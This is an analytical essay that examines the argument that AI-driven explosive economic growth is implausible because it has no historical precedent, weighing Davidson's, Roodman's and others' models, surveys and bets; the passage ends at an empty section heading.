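# The no-precedent objection to forecasts of explosive AI-driven economic growth

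## What the objection says and what it compares

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the value of what an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. It is usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product (GWP) for the whole world. US GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1870s, and most economists who forecast as far ahead as 2100 expect something similar. Some forecasters think AI that can do most human work could raise GWP growth to 30% a year or more, which they call explosive growth. The no-precedent objection is that growth like this has never happened, even during a century and a half of inventions that each transformed daily life.

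Two works make a detailed case for explosive growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) concluded that economics gives no good reason to dismiss explosive growth by 2100, and gave it a probability above 10%. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments on both sides and put the odds at about even, provided that AI capable of replacing human workers arrives this century. Both works state the objection carefully before arguing against it, and they contain some of its clearest versions.

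Forecasters have continued to publish high estimates since. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey of forecasts for the next decade, found estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth ranging from 0.1% to 30%. Near the top are Epoch AI and the economist Anton Korinek, whose scenarios, which are weaker claims than forecasts, reach 18% annual GDP growth. Near the bottom is Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who expects AI to raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years. The survey puts the gap between Korinek and Acemoglu at 25-fold, but it divides a yearly rate by a ten-year total. The gap is more than 200-fold when both are yearly rates. It is easy to compare unlike quantities by mistake in this debate, and the no-precedent objection in its usual form does so too.

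### The argument and its two versions

Written out, the objection has three premises.

1. Income per person in the countries with the most advanced technology has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years, and neither those countries nor the world as a whole has ever grown at anything near 30%.
2. A forecast of future growth should start from past growth, and depart from it only for a strong reason.
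3. AI belongs with electricity, engines and computers, and those technologies left the growth rate where it was.

The conclusion is that growth of 30% a year is implausible.

The forecasting rule is supported by the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that forecasts improve when people supplement an "inside view", built on the details of the case, with an "outside view", built on how often similar things have happened before. The objection resembles an outside view, but Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, classifies the expectation of continued slow growth as an inside view because it depends on particular judgments about population and about how long poorer countries can keep copying richer ones. His own outside view goes back to 10,000 BCE and gives a very different answer. Both sides can therefore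 claim to argue from base rates, and the rule does not determine which base rate to use.

Applying the rule to growth rates themselves gives an "outside the observed range" version of the objection, which requires no view about AI. No country has come near 30%, even with the help of other countries' technology. The usual example is China, whose GDP grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, by Davidson's figures. Davidson's hypothetical objector adds that no country has ever grown faster than 10%, but this is too strong, since Erdil and Besiroglu report one-time rates of around 15% for China. The highest observed rate therefore depends on whether one counts single years or long periods, though 30% is at least double either figure. Davidson replies that growth has exceeded earlier maximums too.

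The same rule applied to inventions gives a "past technologies did not do it" version of the objection. This version does need the premise that AI is an invention like the others. Much of its material comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that a desktop computer now gives each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. The managing editor of the journal that published the essay, who writes the economics blog Conversable Economist, takes this as a reason to expect only a modest effect from AI for a decade or two. Jones is less sure. He is the economist most associated with the chart of steady growth, but he thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, slowly at first.

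The two versions of the objection count against different forecasts. One version compares forecasts with the range of growth rates observed so far. If that range covers every country, it includes growth of 8% a year. The other version is that new technologies do not change the growth trend, which counts against a forecast of 4% as well as one of 30%.

The probability that the argument from past technologies supports depends on which technologies are counted. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have not yet happened, gives a chance of 1 in n + 2 that the next trial will succeed after n trials without a success. Erdil and Besiroglu name four technologies when they state the objection (computers, electricity, cars and aeroplanes), which would give AI a one in six chance. In the passage that Conversable Economist quotes, Jones names about nine, from electrification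 to the internet, which would give one in eleven. These chances are not negligible, but they are not very solid, because transistors, personal computers and the internet are hardly separate trials, and counting every useful invention since 1870 would give a chance close to zero. Erdil and Besiroglu accept a very low starting probability for a generic technology such as fusion power, which they would expect to be valuable without causing explosive growth. They dispute whether AI that can do nearly all human work belongs on the same list.

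### The record behind the 2%

The main evidence is a chart of US income per person in Jones's slides for a February 2026 talk, which has the same title as his essay. The chart uses a ratio scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes, so steady growth appears as a straight line. A line rising at 2.0% a year fits the data remarkably well from 1870 to the present. The one large dip is the Great Depression of the 1930s, and the economy made up the loss during and after the Second World War.

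Other measurements are a little lower. Roodman gives 1.7% a year since 1820, and Davidson 1.8% since 1870. These small differences compound. Over 150 years, growth of 2% a year multiplies income nearly 20 times, and growth of 1.7% about 12 times. The starting date matters too. In Davidson's reading of the US data, growth sped up during the nineteenth century and then settled, so a chart that starts in 1870 begins at roughly the point where growth became steady.

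Davidson notes that the trend of steady growth is less striking for England and for Western Europe as a whole than for the United States. England's total output, for instance, grew faster after the First World War than before it. Objectors who say "the frontier" usually mean the United States, where growth has been steadiest.

US growth has also varied over time. Davidson, writing in 2021, saw a slowdown since about 2000, but productivity has picked up more recently. According to the think tank EIG (2026), if annual US productivity growth rose from 1.5% to 2.2% and stayed there, GDP per person would be 7% higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been. That gain would be substantial but "hardly unprecedented", since productivity grew by nearly 3% a year during the 1995–2004 boom. Productivity and income per person are different measures, but a similar point applies to income. Its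 steady 2% growth is an average across good and bad decades, so growth could be a percentage point higher for ten years without breaking the historical pattern.

Growth figures for recent decades are good enough, although new products and free services are hard to price. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014. Figures for earlier periods are reconstructions. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* covers the years 1 to 2025 by combining figures from Eurostat, the OECD, the IMF and the World Bank with two databases of historical estimates named after the economic historian Angus Maddison. The oldest points in such series are centuries or more apart, so nobody has observed year-by-year world growth in the ninth century, for example. The claim that growth never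 stayed near 30% is still safe, because a decade at that pace would have multiplied output about 14 times, too large an increase for errors in the estimates to plausibly conceal.

### Income per person at the frontier, or output of the whole world

The usual form of the objection mistakenly compares two growth rates that measure different things. The 2% is growth in income per person in one rich country, and the 30% is growth in total world output.

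Davidson explains that economists commonly split world growth into three parts. Frontier growth is the rise in income per person where technology is most advanced, and it depends on new ideas. Catch-up growth is the extra speed of poorer countries that adopt technology already in use elsewhere. Population growth adds workers and consumers. Japan's income, for example, rose very fast while it was catching up with the leaders, but Roodman points out that this rapid expansion proved transitional. China's growth of nearly 10% a year is also catch-up growth, so it is weak evidence of how fast an economy can grow when there is no more advanced economy to copy.

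With all three parts included, the world economy was growing at about 3% a year when Davidson wrote in 2021. Growth was faster over a somewhat longer period. Roodman (2020) reports in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which works out to 3.7% a year. A rise to 30% is a tenfold acceleration from 3%, but it looks fifteenfold when compared with the frontier's 2%, so the mismatch makes the objection seem somewhat stronger than it is. The distortion comes almost entirely from the low number, because if population grows by 1% a year, 30% growth in total output is still nearly 29% per person.

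An objector can reasonably defend using the frontier as the comparison. Catch-up growth ends when there is nothing left to copy, and population growth is fading too: even the high variant of the United Nations projection that Roodman uses has it falling from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Without those two sources, only frontier growth remains, which is why Roodman's inside view has world growth settling at 2.5% a year or less. Davidson concedes that world growth cannot keep accelerating for long unless frontier growth accelerates as well. Frontier growth is therefore the right measure of how much would have to change, but it is a poorer guide to whether growth rates can change at all, because the steady stretch covers only 150 years and the much longer world series contains large accelerations.

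### What counts as explosive growth, and how fast it is

Davidson defines explosive growth simply as growth of GWP above 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu tighten this. In their definition, GWP in a given year must exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year:

Y(t) > 1.3 × max Y(s), for all years s before t

where Y is GWP after inflation. The reference to the earlier maximum keeps out recoveries from disaster. Suppose a war cut world output from 100 to 60 and it then bounced back to 90 within a year. That is growth of 50%, but 90 is well short of 130, so the year does not count.

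An economy growing at a constant annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. A few values show how far apart the two sides are.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (US income per person) | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 3% (world output around 2021) | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 10% (roughly China's catch-up pace) | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 18% (the highest of Korinek's scenarios) | 4.2 years | 5.2 times |
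| 30% (explosive growth) | 2.6 years | 14 times |

An economy growing at 30% a year would match the last 150 years of frontier growth in a little over 11 years. Much of the objection's intuitive force comes from how hard it is to picture a society building and staffing that much, and getting used to the change, in the time it now takes to plan and open a large airport.

However, the definition is more permissive than the table suggests, because one year above the threshold is enough. This matters for the argument from past technologies, which concerns the long-run growth rate. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inventions that keep productivity growing faster for a long time from inventions such as the light bulb, which raise growth only while people are adopting them. Once everyone has electric light, output per hour stays higher, but its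 growth rate falls back. If AI turned out to be like the light bulb, the objector would be right that it had not changed the long-run rate, but growth could still have been explosive during adoption. For example, a tenfold rise in world output over eight years or less requires average growth of more than 30% a year.

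## Whether the range of past growth rates limits future ones

The objection's second premise is that forecasters should start from past growth. In its simplest application, this means that world growth will never come near 30% a year because it never has. Davidson replies that this reasoning would have failed repeatedly. On the estimates he uses, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. By the same reasoning, an economist in 5000 BCE would have wrongly ruled out growth of 0.3%, and one in 1750 would have wrongly ruled out 3%. The early figures are rough, but growth was clearly once far slower than it is now.

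Davidson writes in his main text that growth passed 0.3% in 1400, but in his appendix that it had never been higher than 0.3% by 1750. The discrepancy doesn't affect the claim that growth rates rise above their previous maximums, but the last tenfold rise took about 500 years if the first date is right and about 150 if the second is.

Davidson concedes most on speed. A rise in growth from 3% to 30% by 2100, about 80 years after he wrote, would be faster than any earlier tenfold rise. But he argues that the time between such rises has been getting shorter. In 1700, it would have been a mistake to expect the next tenfold rise to take thousands of years because the previous one had. He thinks it would be a similar mistake now to expect the next one to take hundreds of years.

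Davidson also considers whether people could have foreseen 3% growth. Human populations had grown quickly after plagues and on newly settled land, so there was some evidence that an economy could expand at that pace. Davidson answers that the growth of mouse populations similarly hints that faster rates are possible, and adds elsewhere that some plankton populations can double in a day. These hints are weaker than those from human colonies, because mice do not face regulatory constraints such as planning permission, as human economies do.

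The reply shows that the ceiling does not hold as a general rule, but it does not rule out a narrower rule that world growth never rises tenfold within a single century. By Davidson's own dates, it never has. Whether the narrower rule will continue to hold depends on whether the shortening of the waits is a real pattern.

### Three ways to count tenfold rises

Davidson does not turn his dates into a probability. The two calculations below use the dates in his main text but are not his.

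Suppose a tenfold rise in the growth rate is equally likely in every century. There have been two in the 70 centuries since 5000 BCE, which gives a chance of about 3% per century. An objector could reasonably start from this number, which is low but not negligible. However, the calculation assumes that a century of Neolithic farming is as good a test as the twentieth century, with its universities and industrial laboratories.

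The waits might instead shrink by a constant proportion. The first lasted about 6,400 years and the second about 500, roughly a thirteenth as long. The third should then have lasted about 39 years, with growth reaching 30% around 1940, but world growth was still about 3% when Davidson wrote. Using the appendix's date of 1750 makes the prediction even less accurate, putting 30% growth within four years of 1900.

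The failed prediction counts against extending Davidson's pattern mechanically. It doesn't refute his more modest point, that a long wait last time is no reason to expect another. But two waits are too few to establish a pattern, and anyone who uses them to forecast growth this century has to explain why the pattern failed in the 20th century.

Erdil and Besiroglu do the counting differently. They measure history by how far growth has accelerated, not by years, and count the things that have stopped it. Growth rates have risen by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, since the agricultural era. One bottleneck appeared over that stretch, when population stopped rising along with output. They want the chance that another appears before growth rises by one more order of magnitude, which is to say tenfold. For this they use a version of Laplace's rule that works with continuous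 stretches instead of separate trials:

chance of a new bottleneck = 1 − 1 / (1 + next stretch / past stretch)

= 1 − 1 / (1 + 1 / 1.5)

= 1 − 0.6 = 40%

Erdil and Besiroglu's figure leaves a 60% chance that nothing new gets in the way. This isn't directly comparable with 3% per century, because it assumes that AI has set growth accelerating again, which the objector doubts will happen. Their figure also rests on a single past bottleneck, though it is not very sensitive to the length of the stretch. With two orders of magnitude, as in Davidson's dates, the same formula gives 33% rather than 40%.

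They then argue that the true chance is well below 40%, for several reasons.

- **Energy and land.** The sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Output could therefore grow about a hundredfold even if each unit needed as much energy and land as it does today. At a steady 30% a year, that room would last almost 18 years.
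- **Machines and buildings.** China's best years show that an economy can expand at about 15%. Explosive growth needs twice that, in a world where AI would be helping to build the factories.
- **Returns to scale.** In their model, growth can become explosive if doubling every input that investment can increase raises output by about 60% or more. Estimates for labour and capital today are well above this.
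- **Digital workers.** Even if some input did eventually run short, a rapid increase in the number of AI workers could produce explosive growth for a while.

They end by calling it "unlikely" that such a bottleneck blocks explosive growth, but admit that the acceleration could be short and stop below 30%. The detailed evidence moves them away from the base rate without making them confident. Perhaps it should move them less, because energy, land and machinery are obvious inputs to check. The 40% is meant to cover bottlenecks that nobody has thought of, as few economists in 1800 would have thought of falling birth rates.

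### China, Guyana and the wartime United States

Whether it is true that no country has ever grown this fast depends on the wording.

China's output grew more than thirtyfold over four decades, at an average of 9.5% a year. Its growth reached 15.4% in its best years, but it never held that rate for decades. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) overstates this record when it compares an "extreme" scenario from the AI company Anthropic, with growth of 15.4% a year, to China's sustained pace over a quarter of a century. Over 25 years, output grows about 10 times at 9.5% a year and about 36 times at 15.4%.

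Guyana, a country of under a million people, began producing oil offshore at the end of 2019. According to the IMF, its economy grew by more than 40% in 2020 and more than 60% in 2022. The growth came from the new industry, which became larger than the rest of the economy, rather than from recovery after a slump.

Frontier economies have also had years of fast growth. According to official figures, the US economy grew 17% to 19% a year from 1941 to 1943, when the government put idle workers and factories to work making arms. Wartime output is hard to value because arms aren't sold on an open market, but even a generous estimate puts growth well below 30% a year.

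| Claim | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| No country has grown faster than 10% in a year | No: China reached about 15% |
| No country has grown by 30% in a year | No: Guyana has, more than once |
| No large economy has averaged 10% for four decades | Yes, though China came close |
| No frontier economy has grown by 30% in a year | Yes: the US peak was about 19% |
| The world economy has never grown by 30% in a year | Yes |

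Guyana's growth does not weaken the claim about the frontier, because foreign companies brought the technology and most of the capital, and foreign customers bought the oil. The world as a whole has no outside supplier or customer. But Guyana does show that a modern economy can grow by 30% without its institutions or statistics breaking down, at least when the growth is concentrated in one industry.

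This bears on Davidson's suggestion, in his arguments about bottlenecks, that it would be enough for a single country to remove its obstacles to growth. That might be enough eventually, but not quickly. If the rest of the world grew at 3%, a country producing a quarter of world output would have to more than double its output in a year to bring world growth to 30%. Otherwise it would have to grow extremely fast for long enough to become most of the world economy.

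### Who starts from a low probability

The most comprehensive survey Davidson found of expert growth forecasts to 2100 gives his view little support. The experts' mean forecast for growth in income per person worldwide was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. All of them thought it at least 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. Their answers are consistent with a 9% chance of explosive growth, but Davidson thinks the experts considered it far less likely, because normal curves fitted their answers well and imply a chance far below 1%.

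He offers three caveats. The experts did not specialise in long-run forecasting, and on average they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. The questionnaire included growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and a warm-up question on recent US growth, but nothing about the longer acceleration or about AI. It also included no questions about outcomes the experts considered less than 10% likely.

The caveat about prompts is the most damaging, because the survey in effect gave respondents the reference class and then recorded that they had used it. A fourth problem, which Davidson does not raise, is that the experts were forecasting average growth over many decades, while a single year of fast enough growth would count as explosive. Suppose income per person grew by 2% a year for 75 years and then by 30% a year for five. The average would be 3.6%, only about 1.3 standard deviations above the experts'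 mean. Someone could therefore have given the survey's typical answer and still expected explosive growth at the end of the century.

More recent surveys mention AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 outperforms all software engineers and matches highly competent chief executives. Their economic forecasts were much less certain under that scenario than overall. Their forecasts for US growth in 2030 were higher than most official and private ones, which are closer to 2%. Asking economists about AI seems to raise their growth forecasts, though not to anywhere near 30%.

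Arguments change people's forecasts less. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), an essay by a self-described sceptic, describes a 2022 tournament in which the same institute brought together 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The median AI expert gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 5%. After the participants exchanged arguments, with rewards for predicting what the other group would say, the experts' median was still 25% and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views each spent between 20 and 80 hours on the other side's case, and their forecasts did not converge either.

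The essay's explanation is that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people keep the beliefs they started with, which come from a lifetime of evidence that has almost nothing to do with AI. The arguments in *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu's 2023 debate about explosive growth for the magazine, were much the same as today's. I think this explanation is largely right, but it implies a bias. Everyone alive has lived entirely within the 150 years of steady frontier growth, so beliefs that come from experience will favour the recent record over the longer one, whether or not the recent record is the better guide.

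Davidson singles out one sceptic, the George Mason University economist Bryan Caplan, for giving 30% growth an extremely low starting probability. Caplan wrote for Econlib (2016) that the world economy "will never double in size annually", whatever happens with AI, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. But doubling annually means growing by 100%, so someone could accept all of this and still expect 30% growth.

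Caplan has since bet against the lower figure, growth of more than 30% in a year. Under the terms in *Explosive Growth Bet*, he wins if world output never exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak before 2043. He staked $2,000 of shares in the S&P 500, valued in July 2023, against $500 from Matthew Barnett, who expects AI workers to multiply much faster than people can. At those odds, Caplan should put the chance of such growth below 20%. His main reason is political. He argues that growth cannot explode where building permits take a decade to get, and that regulation has held back nuclear power for generations. Yet in his example he again asks how output could "more than double in a year", which is over three times the growth rate in the bet.

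Caplan's case is less of an outside view than it appears. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he compares AI with electricity and the internet, and expects it to take decades to have its full effect. But his points about permits and nuclear power are claims about how particular obstacles work, and they need the same scrutiny as the other side's claims. Davidson thinks the incentive to remove obstacles would be huge. He puts the chance that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth at less than half, though he says he has spent very little time on the question.

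### The 2033 wager

A larger bet, agreed in August 2026, comes closer to testing the claim about the frontier. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person, after inflation, is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure recorded a year or more earlier. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a recession does not count. The terms also exclude AI systems from the population count.

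The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total on fast growth, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) later reported larger stakes for Moll, $80,000 against $20,000, and named Dwarkesh Patel and Robin Hanson as supporters of the opposing sides. The odds are four to one in both accounts, and the article did not explain why the stakes differ.

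Those odds break even at a 20% chance, so they separate people who think the chance is higher from people who think it is lower. Those betting on fast growth probably need to put the chance well above 20%, because they would win only when the country had just become much richer and the money mattered less to them. Even 20% by 2033 is high compared with the tournament, where the median AI expert gave a 25% chance that the whole world would reach a similar growth rate by 2100.

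The threshold is half the growth rate that explosive growth requires, and it has a precedent. Output per person in the United States rose by more than 15% a year at the start of the 1940s, when it was already above its earlier peak. A win for the fast-growth side would show that AI can raise output in peacetime as fast as wartime mobilisation did, but a loss would be little evidence about growth in 2060.

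### Davidson's own probability

Davidson's alternative to starting with a low probability of explosive growth is the "ignorance story". On this view, we do not really know why growth increased so much over the past 10,000 years or why frontier growth has been so steady for the past 150, so we do not know whether growth will increase again or how long the steadiness will last. Ruling out explosive growth would require rejecting every theory on which it is plausible, and we know too little to do that with confidence.

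He also doubts that the steady trend will continue. Slowing population growth should mean fewer new researchers, and he gives only about a 25% chance that frontier income per person keeps growing at around 2% until 2100. On this view, simply extrapolating from past growth is fairly risky.

Davidson gives two estimates of the probability of explosive growth this century. In the main text, he puts it at more than 10%, multiplying a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that it then causes explosive growth. In the appendix, he puts it at about 30%. The two estimates are compatible because the first is a minimum. For example, a 60% chance that the AI arrives in time and a 50% chance that it then causes explosive growth would give 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu report the 30% as conditional on advanced AI being developed, but Davidson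 states it without that condition, so his claim is considerably stronger than the one they report.

Ignorance is a good reason not to assign explosive growth a probability of zero, but it does not support either number over, say, 1%. Davidson bases the one-third probability on economic models in which AI replaces human workers, and on a judgment of how far to trust them. The history of growth rates is consistent with both a low starting probability and a high one, and the difference between them depends mostly on whether those models describe AI correctly.

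## What the long record of accelerating growth shows

Everyone in this debate accepts that the world economy grew far more slowly in antiquity than it does now, but they disagree about how growth sped up. If it sped up gradually, because larger economies grow faster, the steady 2% growth of the past 150 years could be a pause in a much longer trend. If it jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution, there may be no such trend to resume.

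### Roodman's equation

Roodman makes the most rigorous case for the gradual account. He fitted a single equation to estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Without its random term and a tiny allowance for depreciation, the equation is

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

Here y is GWP, dy/dt is the speed at which it rises, and s is a constant. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s × y^B. If B is zero, the growth rate stays at s and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, and growth is super-exponential. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by about 46%.

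If B is above zero, output reaches infinity at a finite date, because each doubling time is shorter than the last by the same proportion. With B at 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes just under 14, and the infinite series takes about 63 years in total.

We would expect B to be positive because people can share an idea without using it up. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Suppose that over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Twice the workers, machines and skills would produce two units, and better technology doubles that to four. The economy can now invest four times as much, so in the next generation each input rises from two units to six, and output rises from four to 36. That is a ninefold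 increase, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

The random term in Roodman's model adds a shock at every moment, and each shock has lasting effects. A plague that shrinks the economy, for example, also slows its later growth. Roodman simulated twenty histories starting in 10,000 BCE. In one, output exploded to infinity by 3000 BCE, while in others it had not done so by 5000 CE. He hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but it remained almost certain. Starting from GWP in 2019, the model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes, and a median explosion year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Annual growth passes 30% before the explosion. Davidson reports that the same model gives a median of 2043 for the first year this happens, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

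These ranges understate the uncertainty because they don't account for the choice of data. Roodman also fitted the model to data going back a million years, and to annual instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950. The four combinations of these choices give median explosion years from 2041 to 2073, and he only mildly prefers the one that gives 2047.

Roodman thinks the model's prediction of infinite output means that it omits something that becomes important at high growth rates, such as the time innovations take to spread, the supply of energy, or the way people respond to rapid change. When he added natural resources, which production depletes, to a related model, output shot up and then collapsed to almost nothing. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could expand enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse. This challenges confident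 forecasts of 2% growth, but it is a much weaker claim than a forecast of 30% growth in the 2040s.

### Predicted and actual growth

The model's predictions for the present are easy to check. Without noise or depreciation, the solution of the equation is

y = (s × B × (T − t))^(−1/B)

where t is the current year and T is the explosion year. Substituting this into s × y^B gives a simple rule:

growth rate = 1 / (B × years left)

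An explosion in 2047 would have been 28 years away in 2019, so growth that year should have been 1 / (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%. In 2026, with 21 years left, it should be 8.7%. Growth in 2019 was 2.9% in Roodman's data, and it has averaged close to 3% a year since.

The table below applies the equation to growth since 1000 BCE. The middle column is the growth rate implied by the size of the economy at the start of each period, using Roodman's estimates of s and B. The last column is the average growth rate over that period in his data.

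| Period | Growth the equation implies at the start | Average growth in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.08% | 0.13% |
| 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.21% | 0.17% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.33% | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1970 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 1970–1990 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2010 | 4.1% | 3.5% |
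| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

The equation fits 3,000 years of history well for one with so few parameters, but its errors are not random. Growth was faster than the equation predicts from the eighteenth century until after 1970, and has been slower since. Roodman finds the same pattern when he fits the model only to data from before each date. GWP in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the histories simulated from earlier data, the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high, and those since 1990 have all been low.

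Growth was still very fast around 1960, but it stopped accelerating then and no longer fit the earlier pattern. World output rose almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019, while its growth rate fell. Davidson attributes the change to the demographic transition, after which higher output no longer led to more people.

The predicted date has also moved later. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047, so the predicted explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and 28 years away in 2019.

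### Starting from today's growth rate

Roodman's model treats the slow growth of recent decades as a run of bad luck, so it predicts an immediate return to growth of about 7%. Davidson built a "growth multiplier" model that starts from the actual growth rate instead. He divided history into stretches in which GWP rose by 60%, and calculated how much the growth rate changed from each stretch to the next. He then projected growth by drawing from these changes at random, with more weight on recent ones.

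Historically, the growth rate rose by about 40% on average each time gross world product doubled. If that pattern continued without random variation, growth that started at 3.5% in 2020 would pass 30% after seven doublings, or about 65 years. The first two doublings would take 35 of those years and bring growth to about 7%. Roodman's model in effect assumes that those two slow doublings have already happened, which is the main reason its dates are so much earlier.

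In his overview, Davidson says that this correction delays explosive growth by about 40 years. His preferred settings delay the median date by about 50 years, from 2043 to 2093. They give a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens. Davidson does not take the precise numbers seriously, and thinks the model probably overcorrects, since growth might partly return to its long-run trend. However, the model may still overestimate growth, because it assumes that growth will again speed up as output rises, which has not happened for 60 years.

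### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

In a 1960 article in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the same equation to 2,000 years of world population estimates and projected that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman thinks they chose a Friday the 13th as a joke, but the curve did fit the data well.

The projection soon went wrong. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, eight years after the article, and has since fallen by about half. When Roodman fitted his own model to population data up to 2019, the median explosion year was 2175, with a standard error of 48 years.

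The failure shows that a curve can fit 2,000 years of data closely and still go wrong when the causes of growth change. Nothing in the fit indicated that birth rates were about to fall. This is a strong reason not to use Roodman's curve to predict when output will explode.

The failure does not show that the earlier acceleration was an illusion, or that output can grow only as fast as population. Output growth has slowed less than population growth, because income per person kept rising. The failure also does not refute forecasts based on AI, which depend on machines doing the work that extra people used to do, not on extending the old curve.

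### How much of the acceleration is guesswork

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on drafts of Roodman's paper and Davidson's report, doubts that there was a long acceleration. He argues that the premodern figures are mostly guesswork, and that a single slow transition between roughly 1500 and 1900 fits the evidence as well as continuous acceleration does.

The early part of Roodman's series is largely a record of population, which is itself uncertain. His figure for 10,000 BCE is an estimate of four million people multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. He had income estimates for only a few dates before 1500, and between those dates he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. In his series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

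Even taken at face value, the early data do not show a smooth acceleration. Growth averaged 0.07% a year between 4000 and 3000 BCE, but only 0.04% between 1 and 1000 CE. Gross world product was about 27 times larger at the start of the later period, so growth should have been about six times faster under Roodman's equation. Davidson concedes that the true growth rate may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600 CE.

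Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Garfinkel focused on whether the growth rate had risen in proportion to output, which would make B equal to one, close to what the economist Michael Kremer estimated from population data in 1993. Roodman pointed out that any B above zero leads to an explosion. His own estimate of B is 0.55, nine standard errors below one, so he also rejects the claim that Garfinkel attacked.

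Roodman is right about the mathematics, but his reply does not rule out Garfinkel's alternative. If growth had jumped once from 0.1% to 3%, fitting Roodman's equation to the data would still give a positive B, because growth would be faster in the years when output was larger. Roodman finds it plausible that growth accelerated in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that those episodes have ended.

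Tests with altered data also cannot show that the equation is the right one, only that the forecast does not depend on exact ancient figures. When Roodman divided his earliest GWP figures by about 2.7 and made smaller changes to later ones, the median explosion year moved from 2047 to 2050. When he multiplied them instead, it moved to 2043. Davidson discarded the oldest data, starting the series at various dates from 2000 BCE to 1800 CE. The model always predicted explosive growth eventually, and gave it a probability above 50% by 2100 if the data began in 1300 or earlier. Davidson says this is unsurprising because the model will predict an explosion from any series in which growth rises on average.

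### Kremer's five regions

Better evidence for the gradual account comes from regions that could not share ideas. Kremer compared five that were cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. All began with hunter-gatherers. By 1500, they ranked in the same order by technology as by initial population, as we would expect if more people produce more ideas.

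A perfect match among five regions would happen by chance only once in 120 times, so a common cause is a more plausible explanation than luck. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have had more plants and animals suitable for domestication than Australia, which might explain its earlier farming even if the number of inventors had no effect.

Kremer's comparison supports the mechanism behind Roodman's equation more than the equation itself. The ranking shows that larger populations ended up with better technology, but not how much faster they progressed, and it provides little evidence about whether world growth accelerated smoothly. Davidson considers the mechanism important to long-run growth, but accepts that structural changes around the Industrial Revolution mattered too.

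### Hanson's growth modes

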